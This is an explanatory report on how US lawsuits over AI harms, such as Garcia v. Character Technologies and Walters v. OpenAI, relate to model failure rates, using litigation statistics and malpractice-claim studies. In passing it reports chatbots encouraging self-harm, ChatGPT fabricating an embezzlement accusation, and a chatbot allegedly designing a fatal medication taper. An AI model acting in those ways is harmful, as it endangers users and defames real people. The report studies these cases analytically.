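# What litigated AI harm cases can and cannot tell us about model failure rates

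## Failure rates, lawsuits and the steps between them

AI harm litigation consists of lawsuits in which people claim that an AI system injured them or someone close to them. US examples include a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, and a radio host's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT output that falsely accused him of embezzlement. Such cases expose details, down to individual chat messages, that would otherwise stay inside a company or a family. But a list of lawsuits doesn't directly measure how often AI systems fail, because many steps separate a failure from a lawsuit, and a failure can drop out at any of them. Nobody may notice it, a lawyer may decline the case, or the company may pay before anyone files. How much we can learn about failure rates from a list of cases depends on how many failures drop out, and which ones.

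### Failure, harm and exposure

A *failure* is an event in which an AI system violates its specification, its developer's stated policy or a stated safety standard. *Harm* is the injury or loss that sometimes follows. If a chatbot encourages a safety tester posing as a teenager to self-harm, the chatbot has failed, but no one has been harmed. *Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a failure could have occurred, such as conversations with a chatbot, miles driven by a self-driving car or decisions made by a hiring program. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by exposure.

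A count of cases doesn't account for how much a system is used, so it can rise while the failure rate falls. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) contains an example where this probably happened. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The conversations where the chatbot failed in this way rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, rose sixfold, from two to twelve.

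The levels in that estimate deserve little trust. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and OpenAI had measured bad responses in "challenging" conversations, which probably overstates the rate in ordinary ones. The direction of change is more reliable, though still uncertain. In their model, there was a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per use fell, and a 10% chance that harm per use had risen.

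Regulators who collect failure reports face the same gap. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company can report the most crashes because its vehicles drive more miles or transmit better crash data than a rival's. In its *Initial Data Release Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, NHTSA said that the figures could not support safety comparisons between manufacturers. Lawsuits have the further problem that nobody is required to file them.

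### The stages of a US civil suit

A suit opens with a *complaint*, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) sets out what happened, why the defendant is legally responsible and what the court should order. A federal complaint must plausibly allege that the defendant broke the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* (2026), but the plaintiff doesn't have to prove it until later. Anyone can read nearly all federal complaints through PACER, the courts' online records system. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (October 2026) describes a complaint filed in a California state court. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she tapered off the medication that was keeping her alive. At that point the public had only an allegation. The defendant's answer, normally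 due within 21 days in federal court, adds the other side's version, which is also untested.

Before answering the complaint, the defendant can file a *motion to dismiss*, arguing that the suit cannot succeed in law. The judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true when deciding the motion, so the resulting order can look like a set of findings. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the mother's claims of negligence and failure to warn, among others, to go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The order recounts her son's last messages to a chatbot in detail, but the judge took all of it from the complaint. The order is a ruling on law, which establishes that the story, if true, could support a claim.

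A dismissal doesn't establish the facts either. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviews 559 federal court opinions involving AI and argues that many depend on a threshold question, such as whether the court has jurisdiction or whether the user agreed to private arbitration. It cites *Force v. Facebook*, in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230, a statute that shields online platforms from liability for other people's content, barred claims about Facebook's recommendation algorithm. The court never decided whether the algorithm had caused harm.

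A case that survives usually moves to *discovery*, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony. In an AI case, the parties could obtain chat logs and internal test results this way, but the material would mostly stay between them. According to guidance for journalists on U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record, and journalists have no right to attend depositions, where lawyers question witnesses under oath. The public usually sees this material only if a party files it in support of a motion or introduces it at trial.

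After discovery, either side can ask for *summary judgment*. The judge grants it if no factual dispute needs a trial and one side is clearly entitled to win under the law. This is again a ruling on law, but it rests on facts that neither side has effectively contested. Those facts are better evidence than a complaint, though a fact may go uncontested because one side offered no evidence against it. The radio host's case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ended this way. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the Georgia court first denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss without explanation, then granted it summary judgment in May 2025. The judge relied on an OpenAI expert's account of the company's efforts to reduce false output, which Walters had not tried to rebut.

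The parties can *settle* at any time, even while a jury is deliberating. A settlement produces no ruling or finding, so the complaint stays on file with its allegations untested. Often the public never learns that the parties settled, and the terms, the amount paid and some of the evidence may also stay private.

A jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides contested facts only at *trial*. The plaintiff has to show that the claims are more likely than not to be true. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, a jury generally decides whether the defendant is responsible for harming the plaintiff, and then how much the defendant must pay. So even a verdict about one person's injury does not establish how often the system does the same thing to other people.

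Trials are also rare. Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, of which 1,681, or 0.4%, had reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. One category of personal injury suits between parties from different states made up two-fifths of the total, but only 115 of those cases reached trial. Without that category, the share is still 0.6%. In 1990, the share for all civil cases was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. These figures exclude state courts, where Walters and the epilepsy patient's parents sued.

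The losing side can *appeal*. Appeal judges generally take no new evidence and accept the trial court's factual findings unless those are clearly erroneous, so an appeal mostly produces another ruling on law. The Congressional Research Service gives a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial in federal civil cases, and a little over ten more for an appeal. At that pace, a case that goes to trial in December 2026 would have been filed in early 2024, about a model that the developer has probably replaced several times since.

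### Liability without failure, and failure without liability

To rule on liability, a court must decide whether the defendant owes the plaintiff something under a particular body of law. Whether the AI system failed is a separate question, so a court can find a defendant liable even if the system did not fail, or not liable even if it did.

*Walters* is about as clean an example of failure without liability as one could ask for. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary falsely described Mark Walters as accused of embezzling from the foundation. The allegation was "entirely fabricated", as Tedone (2026) puts it in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*. Walters still lost, on three independent grounds, which the legal scholar Goldman sets out in *ChatGPT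 Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*:

- Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, knew that ChatGPT could produce fiction and established within 90 minutes that it had done so. A reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the output as fact.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher would, or that it met the stricter test of fault that public figures have to satisfy.
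- Walters conceded that the output had done him no actual damage, and had no route to other kinds of damages.

None of these grounds concerns how often ChatGPT invents accusations. The judge also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a model it knew would make such errors. The judge reasoned that such a rule would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, however careful it had been. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much about AI liability, and it is one state trial court's decision. Still, under the judge's reasoning, a developer can know that its failure rate is above zero and not be liable for defamation.

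*Garcia* shows how a lawsuit could proceed even if every chatbot message matched the developer's specification. The mother complained about what the chatbots wrote to her son, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, and did not let users exclude indecent content. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the app counts as a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, as opposed to ideas or expressions within it. The claim about the missing age check would not depend on whether the messages met the specification. Neither would the failure-to-warn claim, which rests on the mother's statement that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. The court held that a plaintiff may try to prove both theories, but did not find the company liable on either.

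Plaintiffs have a legal reason to build cases this way, because courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces the approach to the litigation over social media addiction, where plaintiffs challenged features such as endless feeds and missing age verification rather than users' posts. A complaint may therefore focus on the sign-up screen even where the model's output caused most of the harm, so its emphasis is a poor guide to what went wrong technically.

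### From failures to recorded cases

One identity ties these pieces together:

recorded cases = exposure × failure rate × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The first two terms multiply to give the number of failures. Each p is a *passage probability*, the chance that a failure, or the resulting case, passes a given filter after passing the earlier ones. For a count of lawsuits, the filters might be that someone notices the failure, connects it to the AI system, finds a lawyer and files suit. A count of trials involves more filters, because the case must also survive motions to dismiss and for summary judgment, and not settle.

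Take two invented models, with all the filters up to filing rolled into one number.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures that lead to a suit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Suits | 10 | 2 |

Model B has ten times Model A's failure rate but a fifth of its suits. Both produce 1,000 failures, so the whole gap in suits comes from the difference in how likely a failure is to lead to a suit. For example, Model B might be an office tool whose contracts send disputes to private arbitration, while Model A talks to the general public.

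Dividing suits by the number of conversations corrects for differences in usage, but not for differences in how often failures lead to suits. If Model A fails once per 100,000 conversations and 1 in 100 of its failures leads to a suit, it has one suit per 10 million conversations. If Model B fails once per 10,000 conversations and 1 in 500 of its failures leads to a suit, it has one per 5 million. B then looks twice as bad as A, although it fails ten times as often. If only 1 in 2,000 of B's failures led to a suit, B would average one suit per 20 million conversations and would look safer than A. Estimating failure rates from suits requires an estimate of the passage probability, the chance that a failure leads to a suit, and that estimate is usually unavailable.

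Counting only trials makes the record even smaller. If AI suits reached trial at the overall federal rate of 0.4%, it would take 250 suits to produce one trial on average, and Model A would need 2.5 billion conversations to produce that many suits. The cases that reach trial are also not a random sample of those filed. The Priest-Klein model, an economic account of which disputes settle and which go to court, starts from this observation.

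The identity also needs a correction, because some suits have no failure behind them:

recorded cases = (exposure × failure rate × passage probabilities) + suits without an underlying failure

The second term covers *false positives*. A plaintiff may blame a chatbot for an injury it had no part in, or sue over a missing warning when the model behaved as specified. Medical device reports have a similar problem. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, cautions that its reports cannot establish how common an event is, partly because no one has verified that the device caused it. A loose definition of an "AI case" adds more false positives. Of the 559 opinions that Yu and Hutson reviewed, 217 concerned the use of AI in legal proceedings, such as a party filing AI-generated documents, and 135 concerned intellectual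 property. Only 38 were classed as harmful conduct, including one about a company that allegedly used an AI service without paying.

A few groundless suits can distort an estimate badly. Suppose three people sue over Model B though it did not fail them, bringing the total to five suits. An analyst who knew B's exposure and passage probability exactly, but took every suit as genuine, would estimate 2,500 failures and a rate of 1 in 4,000, two and a half times the true rate. Each groundless suit adds 500 failures to the estimate, because the analyst assumes that every failure that reaches court stands for 499 others that did not. For Model A, each would add 100.

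The outcome of a suit also does not show whether the model failed. Walters lost even though the model had failed, and a plaintiff could win over a missing age check even if the model had done nothing its developer prohibited.

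## Which failures become lawsuits

Whether a failure becomes a lawsuit depends first on the injured person, then on the lawyers they approach, and finally on the law. Some kinds of failure pass each step more easily than others, so the failures that lead to lawsuits are both few and unrepresentative.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) splits the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. In *naming*, a person realizes that an experience has injured them. In *blaming*, they hold another person or organization responsible for the injury. In *claiming*, they ask that person or organization for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute only if the other side rejects at least part of it, and any lawsuit comes after that.

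The paper's main example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. The disease became a basis for compensation claims only after workers began to see their condition as a problem (naming). A sick worker then had to hold the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible (blaming) before asking either for anything.

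Felstiner and colleagues argue that most injuries drop out during these early steps, and that naming may matter more than any later decision. Naming is also the hardest step to study, because counting unnoticed injuries means finding people who don't know they are injured, and asking them about symptoms may make them notice.

The first two steps are much easier with some AI systems than with others. Someone who talks to a chatbot knows which product it is, and the conversation leaves a transcript that a relative can find afterwards. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may get the same email as one rejected by a recruiter. In *Mobley v. Workday*, one of the cases in Yu and Hutson's review of federal court opinions, the plaintiff alleges that a hiring system biased against people over 40 was built into several employers' application processes. Any single rejection would have looked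 ordinary. Chatbot failures can be hard to spot too. A patient who gets slightly wrong advice about a medication and then deteriorates will probably blame the illness.

The number of suits can therefore change because people learn more, even if the technology stays the same. If a law required employers to tell applicants that software had rejected them, more applicants would sue. News coverage of one suit can also lead people with similar injuries to sue.

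Some failures produce complaints that never turn into legal claims. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, collected 12 database entries on US lawsuits over AI in health care and 19 on other reported harms. In 11 of the 12 lawsuit entries, an insurer, a state agency or another body outside the doctor's office had used the tool to make decisions about a patient's care, such as whether to pay for it. No entry involved a claim against a physician over a decision made with AI. Tools made for doctors failed too, and the 19 reported harms included several, most of which went out of use after complaints about their performance. These failures may have stayed out of court because doctors could get a bad tool withdrawn by complaining, while patients whose insurer had refused to pay had to sue. The sample is tiny, and two of the suits appear in it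 twice, but it shows how a class of failures can be missing from the courts because someone dealt with it earlier.

### Who finds it worth suing

A person who has named an injury and blamed a company for it still has to decide whether to sue. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber (1996) note that fewer than 10% of the victims of medical malpractice and defective products take any legal action. They explain this by arguing that litigation is a far greater burden for some people than for others. The burden includes the stress of confrontation, the uncertainty and the disruption to daily life, as well as the expense.

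In their model, a suit has an expected value to the plaintiff that depends on four things: the chance of winning (π), the damages a court would award (D), the plaintiff's costs (Cₚ) and the defendant's costs (C_d). A person sues if that value is positive. Since higher costs make a suit worth less to the plaintiff, this amounts to a cutoff:

sue if Cₚ < C\*(π, D, C_d)

The cutoff C\* rises with the chance of winning and with the damages. Within any kind of case, the people who sue are those with the lowest costs, so they are unrepresentative of everyone with the same injury.

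The model's less obvious result concerns how much the cost of suing varies from person to person. Suppose the same AI failure has injured two groups of people in the same way. Each person has a 30% chance of winning $200,000, so suing is worthwhile for anyone whose costs are below $60,000. Costs follow a bell curve with an average of $100,000 in both groups, but they are more spread out in the second.

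| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of suing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Standard deviation of costs | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Share who sue | 2.3% | 16% |
| Average cost among those who sue | $53,000 | $39,000 |
| Chance of winning at which that average plaintiff breaks even | 26% | 19% |

Group 2 produces seven times as many suits, although the failure, the injury and the average cost of suing are the same. The people in it who sue also have lower costs, so they would be willing to bring weaker cases.

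Eisenberg and Farber could not observe litigation costs directly, so they assumed that these costs vary more among individuals than among corporations, because a corporation loses money if it sues out of anger or declines to sue out of distaste for litigation. If so, suits by individuals should go to trial more often, and the plaintiffs should win less often. Data on more than 200,000 federal suits from 1986 to 1994 were generally consistent with both predictions. This support is indirect because individuals and corporations differ in many other ways. But if the model is right, suits by individual chatbot users should include more weak cases than, say, copyright suits by publishers.

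Lawyers also screen out some cases. In US injury cases, they usually work for a share of whatever the client recovers. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000) point out in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* that lost income makes up much of a typical malpractice award, so a lawyer earns more by representing people with good salaries. For a small injury, the cost of bringing the case can exceed anything the client could win.

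Small losses can still reach court through a class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together. If a billing chatbot overcharges a million customers by $20 each, nobody will sue over $20, but a lawyer may well take on a case worth $20 million. Yu and Hutson found 37 opinions in class actions. Of these, 25 relied on consumer protection statutes and only 9 on tort law, the body of law that covers most personal injuries. Class actions work best when the claims are nearly identical, as with an overcharge or an unwanted automated call. People treated unfairly by a biased algorithm may have different circumstances, which makes it harder to persuade a judge to hear their claims together.

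### Legal rules that block or encourage suits

Some model failures give nobody a viable legal claim. Negligence law generally requires an injury, which rules out near misses. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose and the user checks with a pharmacist before taking it, the user has no injury to sue over, even though the model failed as badly as if the user had died. To win a constitutional equal protection claim against a public body, a plaintiff must prove that the body intended to discriminate, not just that its algorithm produced unequal results. Intent is very hard to prove when outsiders can't see how the algorithm works.

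Some laws make it easier to sue. Illinois has a biometric privacy statute that lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or facial measurements without consent. Yu and Hutson counted 25 opinions about biometric AI such as facial recognition, and 23 of them concerned privacy. In one, a user of the dating app Bumble alleged that its identity check had recorded their facial geometry without permission. Such a system may be working exactly as its developer intended, so this cluster of cases reflects which claims the law makes easy to bring more than which systems fail most.

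Even a plaintiff with a recognized claim may not get a court to consider it. Yu and Hutson describe several obstacles that recur in AI cases:

- *Arbitration clauses*. Many contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, so a court never hears the case.
- *Standing*. A federal plaintiff has to show a concrete injury of their own. Someone whose data a company misused, with no visible consequence, may fail this test.
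- *Statutory immunity*. In 27 of the opinions, people had sued platform companies over AI-driven systems, mainly for recommending, ranking or moderating content. The companies regularly relied on Section 230, the statute that ended *Force v. Facebook*.

Courts usually apply these rules after someone sues. But lawyers know the rules and can turn away clients whose cases would fail, so the rules probably also reduce the number of suits. A dismissal for lack of standing leaves a public complaint and often a written opinion, but if a customer goes straight to arbitration, there may be no public record.

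A company can therefore reduce the number of suits against it by rewriting its terms of service, without improving its model.

These obstacles also affect what people sue about. According to Yu and Hutson, plaintiffs harmed by an AI system's output often challenge an earlier step, such as how the company collected data or advertised the product, because they have a clearer legal claim there.

### Measuring the filter with hospital records

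Measuring how many failures lead to claims requires a count of failures that doesn't depend on complaints. The best attempts come from medicine. In two large US studies, reviewers read random samples of hospital records and looked for injuries caused by negligence. The researchers then checked which patients in the samples had made malpractice claims.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study covered patients in New York State in 1984. From a sample of records, Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) estimated that the state's hospitals discharged 2.67 million patients that year, that medical care injured about 98,600 of them, and that about 27,200 of those injuries involved negligence. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the sampled records to a statewide list of claims. Studdert and colleagues later repeated the study with 1992 records from Utah and Colorado, where people sued doctors much less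 often. Both studies counted any demand for compensation as a claim, whether or not a lawsuit followed, so the share of injuries that led to a lawsuit must have been lower than the share that led to a claim.

| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records reviewed | 30,195 | 14,700 |
| Negligent injuries found | 280 | 161 |
| Negligent injuries followed by a claim | 8 | 4 |
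| Estimated chance that a negligent injury leads to a claim | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| All claims by patients in the sample | 47 | 18 |
| Claims where reviewers found no negligent injury | 39 (83%) | 14 (78%) |

The New York estimate is lower than 8 out of 280 because the researchers weighted the sample to represent the whole state. Both estimates are based on only a few claims, and the margins of error run from 0% to 3.2% for New York and from 0.1% to 4.9% for Utah and Colorado. Even at the top of those ranges, at least 19 out of 20 negligent injuries would have led to no claim. In Utah and Colorado, the chance of a claim rose only modestly, to 3.8%, for injuries that caused significant or major disability.

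In the matched New York records, the chance that a negligent injury led to a claim was 1.5%. Dividing the statewide totals, 3,570 claims by an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries, gives a misleading 13%, because most of the claims came from patients with no negligent injury that the reviewers could find.

#### Were most of the claims groundless?

The bottom row of the table is the most disputed result. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, accepts that most people injured by negligence never claim, as studies using very different methods have also found. But he argues that the evidence for groundless claims is weak, and he bases much of his argument on the study's own procedure. Of the 47 New York claims, 26 dropped out early in the review, when a reviewer decided that medical care had not caused an injury, so nobody assessed whether the care had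 been negligent. Some of the claims alleged that a doctor had failed to diagnose a disease, and the hospital record might not show a mistake made at an earlier office visit.

The Harvard researchers themselves identified 17 doubtful claims, including some on which reviewers had disagreed. If all 17 involved negligent injuries, the share of claims with a negligent injury would rise from 17% to about half. Baker also recalculated how often two teams of reviewers agreed about negligence. The published figure of 93% included records in which neither team had found an injury, so neither had needed to judge negligence. Without those records, agreement fell to 73%.

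The Utah and Colorado study shares some of this weakness. Studdert and colleagues rechecked every injury that reviewers had flagged, but could not recheck the thousands of records that reviewers had cleared. At the first screening, a nurse had cleared the records for eight of the ten claims with no apparent injury. It seems safe to say that a substantial share of malpractice claims involved no negligent injury, but "about 80%" is too precise, and the real figure could be much lower.

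Even if the 80% figure is right, claims were far from random. In Utah and Colorado, 4 of 161 negligently injured patients made a claim, or 2.5%. Of the other 14,539 patients, 14 did, or 0.1%. Negligently injured patients were thus about 26 times as likely to make a claim. Most claims still came from patients without a negligent injury, because they outnumbered the others by about 90 to 1. Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compare this to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test produces more false alarms than true cases.

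The number of claims may barely change even when safety improves substantially. Suppose the hospitals in the Utah and Colorado sample had cut negligent injuries in half. Claims from negligently injured patients would have fallen from four to two, but the other 14 claims would have remained. The total would have dropped from 18 to 16, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

#### Who stayed silent

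Studdert and colleagues compared 109 Colorado patients who had suffered a negligent injury and made no claim with 256 patients who had made one. The average age was 60 among those who made no claim and 41 among those who did. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of being in the group that made no claim were about seven times higher for patients aged 75 or over than for those aged 18 to 44, and about six times higher for minor injuries than for major ones. They were also three to four times higher for patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older people and people on low incomes, than for the privately insured. The comparison is imperfect because many of the 256 had probably not suffered a negligent injury. But the pattern fits the way lawyers are paid, since they take a share of the award, and awards are smaller for elderly and poor patients, who have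 less income to lose.

In Mansi and Riedl's sample, many of the plaintiffs in health care AI cases were elderly or disabled. Many of these suits were class actions, and advocacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union brought others. People who would rarely sue alone can appear often in court records when an organization sues for them or when one decision rule affects thousands of people in the same way. Without either condition, an isolated error that harms one elderly person is less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

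### How far the hospital results apply to AI

The 1.5% and 2.5% from these studies can't serve as the passage probability for AI, because the hospital studies start from injuries and most AI failures injure nobody. If 1 in 1,000 failures of some chatbot caused an injury and 2% of those injuries led to a claim, only 1 failure in 50,000 would lead to a claim. That result depends as much on the injury rate as on the claim rate.

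An injury caused by AI could be more or less likely to lead to a claim than one caused by medical care. Hospital patients know that they were treated and who treated them, while many people affected by an algorithm don't know that one was used or who provided it. Malpractice is also an old field with specialist lawyers and well-established rules. These differences suggest that AI injuries lead to claims less often. But a chatbot transcript can be much clearer evidence than a medical chart, and lawyers may accept a weak case against a famous AI company because a win would attract other clients. The hospital data don't show which effects are stronger, and the balance probably differs between a chatbot and a hiring program.

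False alarms could well be a bigger problem for AI. In the hospital sample, 1 patient in 90 had a negligent injury. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users and seriously harms a much smaller fraction of them, the unharmed users outnumber the harmed by far more than 90 to 1. Some of the unharmed users will suffer a crisis for unrelated reasons while using it. Even if very few of them or their families blame the chatbot, they could account for a large share of the claims.

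The general pattern is safer to borrow than the percentages. Most negligent injuries led to no claim in three states with quite different habits of suing, and age, insurance and the severity of the injury all affected who claimed. An AI developer could run a similar study on its own product by drawing a random sample of conversations, having reviewers mark the failures without knowing who had complained, and checking which of those users later made a claim. Outsiders generally can't run one because they have no access to the conversations.

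### Court opinions compared with reported incidents

Without such a study, the nearest substitute is to compare lawsuits with another list of AI harms. Yu and Hutson compared their 559 federal opinions with the AI Incident Database as it stood in March 2026. The two lists classify events differently, so only some categories match.

| Type of problem | Incidents | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 (26%) | No clear equivalent |
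| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 (20%) | Spread over several categories |
| Discrimination | 147 (15%) | 22 (4%) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 (9%) | No clear equivalent |
| Privacy and security | 76 (8%) | 43 (8%) |
| Intellectual property | 2 (0.2%) | 135 (24%) |

Percentages of opinions here are shares of all 559 opinions. Yu and Hutson sometimes use a total of 469, which makes the same 22 discrimination opinions 4.7%.

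The gap is largest for intellectual property, and the filters explain much of it. In 57 of the 135 opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another, usually over a patent, trademark or trade secret. A company that thinks a rival has copied its product can easily identify the injury and pay lawyers, and the law gives it a well-defined claim. Few of these disputes involve a model failure relevant to safety. The definition of an incident also contributes to the gap. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says editors should not count an event merely because a company collected data to train an AI. This rule excludes many copyright disputes, regardless of merit.

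System safety is harder to interpret because the database groups events by what went wrong with the technology, whereas courts group them by the legal basis of the claim. A suit over a dangerous chatbot would probably count as "harmful conduct", so "no clear equivalent" doesn't mean that nobody sues over safety failures. Even if all 38 opinions in the "harmful conduct" category concerned safety failures, they would make up only 7% of all opinions, or 11% after removing the 217 about the use of AI in legal proceedings, compared with 26% of incidents. Safety failures are probably underrepresented in the opinions, but measuring by how much would require re-sorting the cases.

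For categories that do line up, we can compare the filters directly. The number of opinions and the number of incidents both depend on how many harmful events occurred. If we divide one by the other, the number of events cancels out:

opinions ÷ incidents = chance of reaching an opinion ÷ chance of reaching the database

The result is 22 ÷ 147, or 0.15, for discrimination and 43 ÷ 76, or 0.57, for privacy, which is nearly four times as high. Relative to its chance of getting into the database, a privacy violation is much more likely than an act of discrimination to produce an opinion. The Illinois statute and the difficulty of proving intent could explain the gap, but it could also appear because journalists find discrimination more newsworthy than privacy violations, and the calculation can't separate the two explanations. It also assumes that "privacy" means the same thing in both lists,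 which Yu and Hutson doubt.

#### What the opinions leave out

Yu and Hutson counted written opinions, which are a small and uneven sample of lawsuits. A case that settles early may never produce one, and a long case may produce several. They searched for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept an opinion only if the search term appeared in its first ten pages. The search would miss an opinion that used only "algorithm" or "automated decision system". A language model then categorized most of the opinions, and its labels closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 50.

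For chatbot injuries, the restriction to federal courts matters most. Many of those suits are in California state court, including the one over the epilepsy patient's death, and the federal sample excludes all of them. The small number of harmful conduct opinions is therefore a poor measure of how many people are suing over chatbots. Because courts are slow, suits over recent products may also not have reached a written decision by April 2026, when the search ended.

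#### What the incident database leaves out

The AI Incident Database, the other side of the comparison, is also filtered, first by what journalists choose to cover and then by what a few people choose to look for. Volunteers and editors build it from public documents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analyzed 962 incidents drawn from 4,743 reports, mainly from news and trade media, and described the resulting statistics as "heavily impacted by sampling bias". A handful of people, mainly the database's own editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports.

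The database also does not record failures in this report's sense. An entry needs an alleged harm or a near miss, so Atherton and McGregor's guide would usually exclude a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on. The database does include deliberate misuse, such as a scam that uses a cloned voice, where the software may have done what the scammer asked. Editors also record allegations without deciding whether they are true, so the list has false positives.

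The two lists also aren't independent. When a lawsuit concerns an event already in the database, editors attach it to the existing entry. But under the guide, editors can date an incident by a court filing if they can't establish when the event or the harm occurred, which suggests that some incidents become known through a lawsuit. A family's complaint can lead to news coverage, which can lead to a database entry. In such cases, finding the same failure in both lists adds no independent evidence about how common it is, because the entry would not exist without the lawsuit.

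## The Priest-Klein model of which cases reach trial

Few lawsuits reach a verdict, because most settle or end with a judge's ruling. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that two sides go to trial when they disagree enough about who will win, which happens mostly in close cases. Their more famous prediction is that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, whatever the law requires. If that were true of AI cases, we could learn almost nothing about how AI systems behave from the share of trials that plaintiffs win.

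### The model step by step

Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires, and call its position y. The plaintiff would certainly win at trial if y is at or above a point called the *decision standard*, y\*, and would certainly lose if y is below it. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a traffic accident on a road with a 30 mph limit, in which y is the driver's speed and y\* is 30.

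Both sides know the standard, but neither knows exactly where their dispute lies. In the traffic case, the driver may remember glancing at the speedometer, while the injured person relies on what they saw. The plaintiff's estimate is yₚ = y + εₚ and the defendant's is y_d = y + ε_d. The errors εₚ and ε_d are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. When σ is small, both sides can predict the result well.

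Each side knows that its estimate could be wrong, so it turns the estimate into a probability. Pₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins. P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same thing, the chance that the *plaintiff* wins:

Pₚ = Φ((yₚ − y\*) / σ)

P_d = Φ((y_d − y\*) / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A side whose estimate equals the standard gives the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning. That chance is 16% if the estimate is one standard deviation below the standard and 84% if it is one standard deviation above.

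The rest is a comparison of costs. J is the damages the defendant pays if the plaintiff wins. Cₚ and C_d are what a trial would cost the plaintiff and the defendant, and Sₚ and S_d are what settling would cost them. The least the plaintiff will accept is PₚJ − Cₚ + Sₚ, and the most the defendant will pay is P_dJ + C_d − S_d. The case goes to trial if the first amount is greater than the second. With C for the two trial costs added together and S for the two settlement costs, this simplifies to:

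Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J

The right-hand side is the extra cost of a trial as a share of the damages. Suppose $1 million is at stake, and each side would spend $125,000 on a trial or $25,000 on reaching a settlement. The right-hand side is then 0.2, so the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's. If the defendant's estimate is higher, the case always settles.

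William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed this condition in the early 1970s, and Priest and Klein later added an explanation of where the two estimates come from. As Klerman and Lee (2025) point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, one part of the condition is certain, because two sides can't settle if no amount suits both. The other part, that they will always settle if some amount does suit both, is an assumption. In practice, one side may hold out for too much and lose a deal that both would have accepted.

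### Why close cases go to trial

The same disagreement about the facts can produce a large or a small disagreement about who will win. Suppose the defendant's estimate of y is always one standard deviation lower than the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the standard, the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, the figures are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. If cases go to trial only when the gap exceeds 20 points, the first case goes to trial and the second settles.

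In the traffic example, suppose each side's estimate of the driver's speed could be off by 5 mph. If the driver was doing 50, one side may think 45 and the other 55, but both expect the driver to lose. If the driver was doing 30, the driver may think 25 and the other side 35, so each expects to win.

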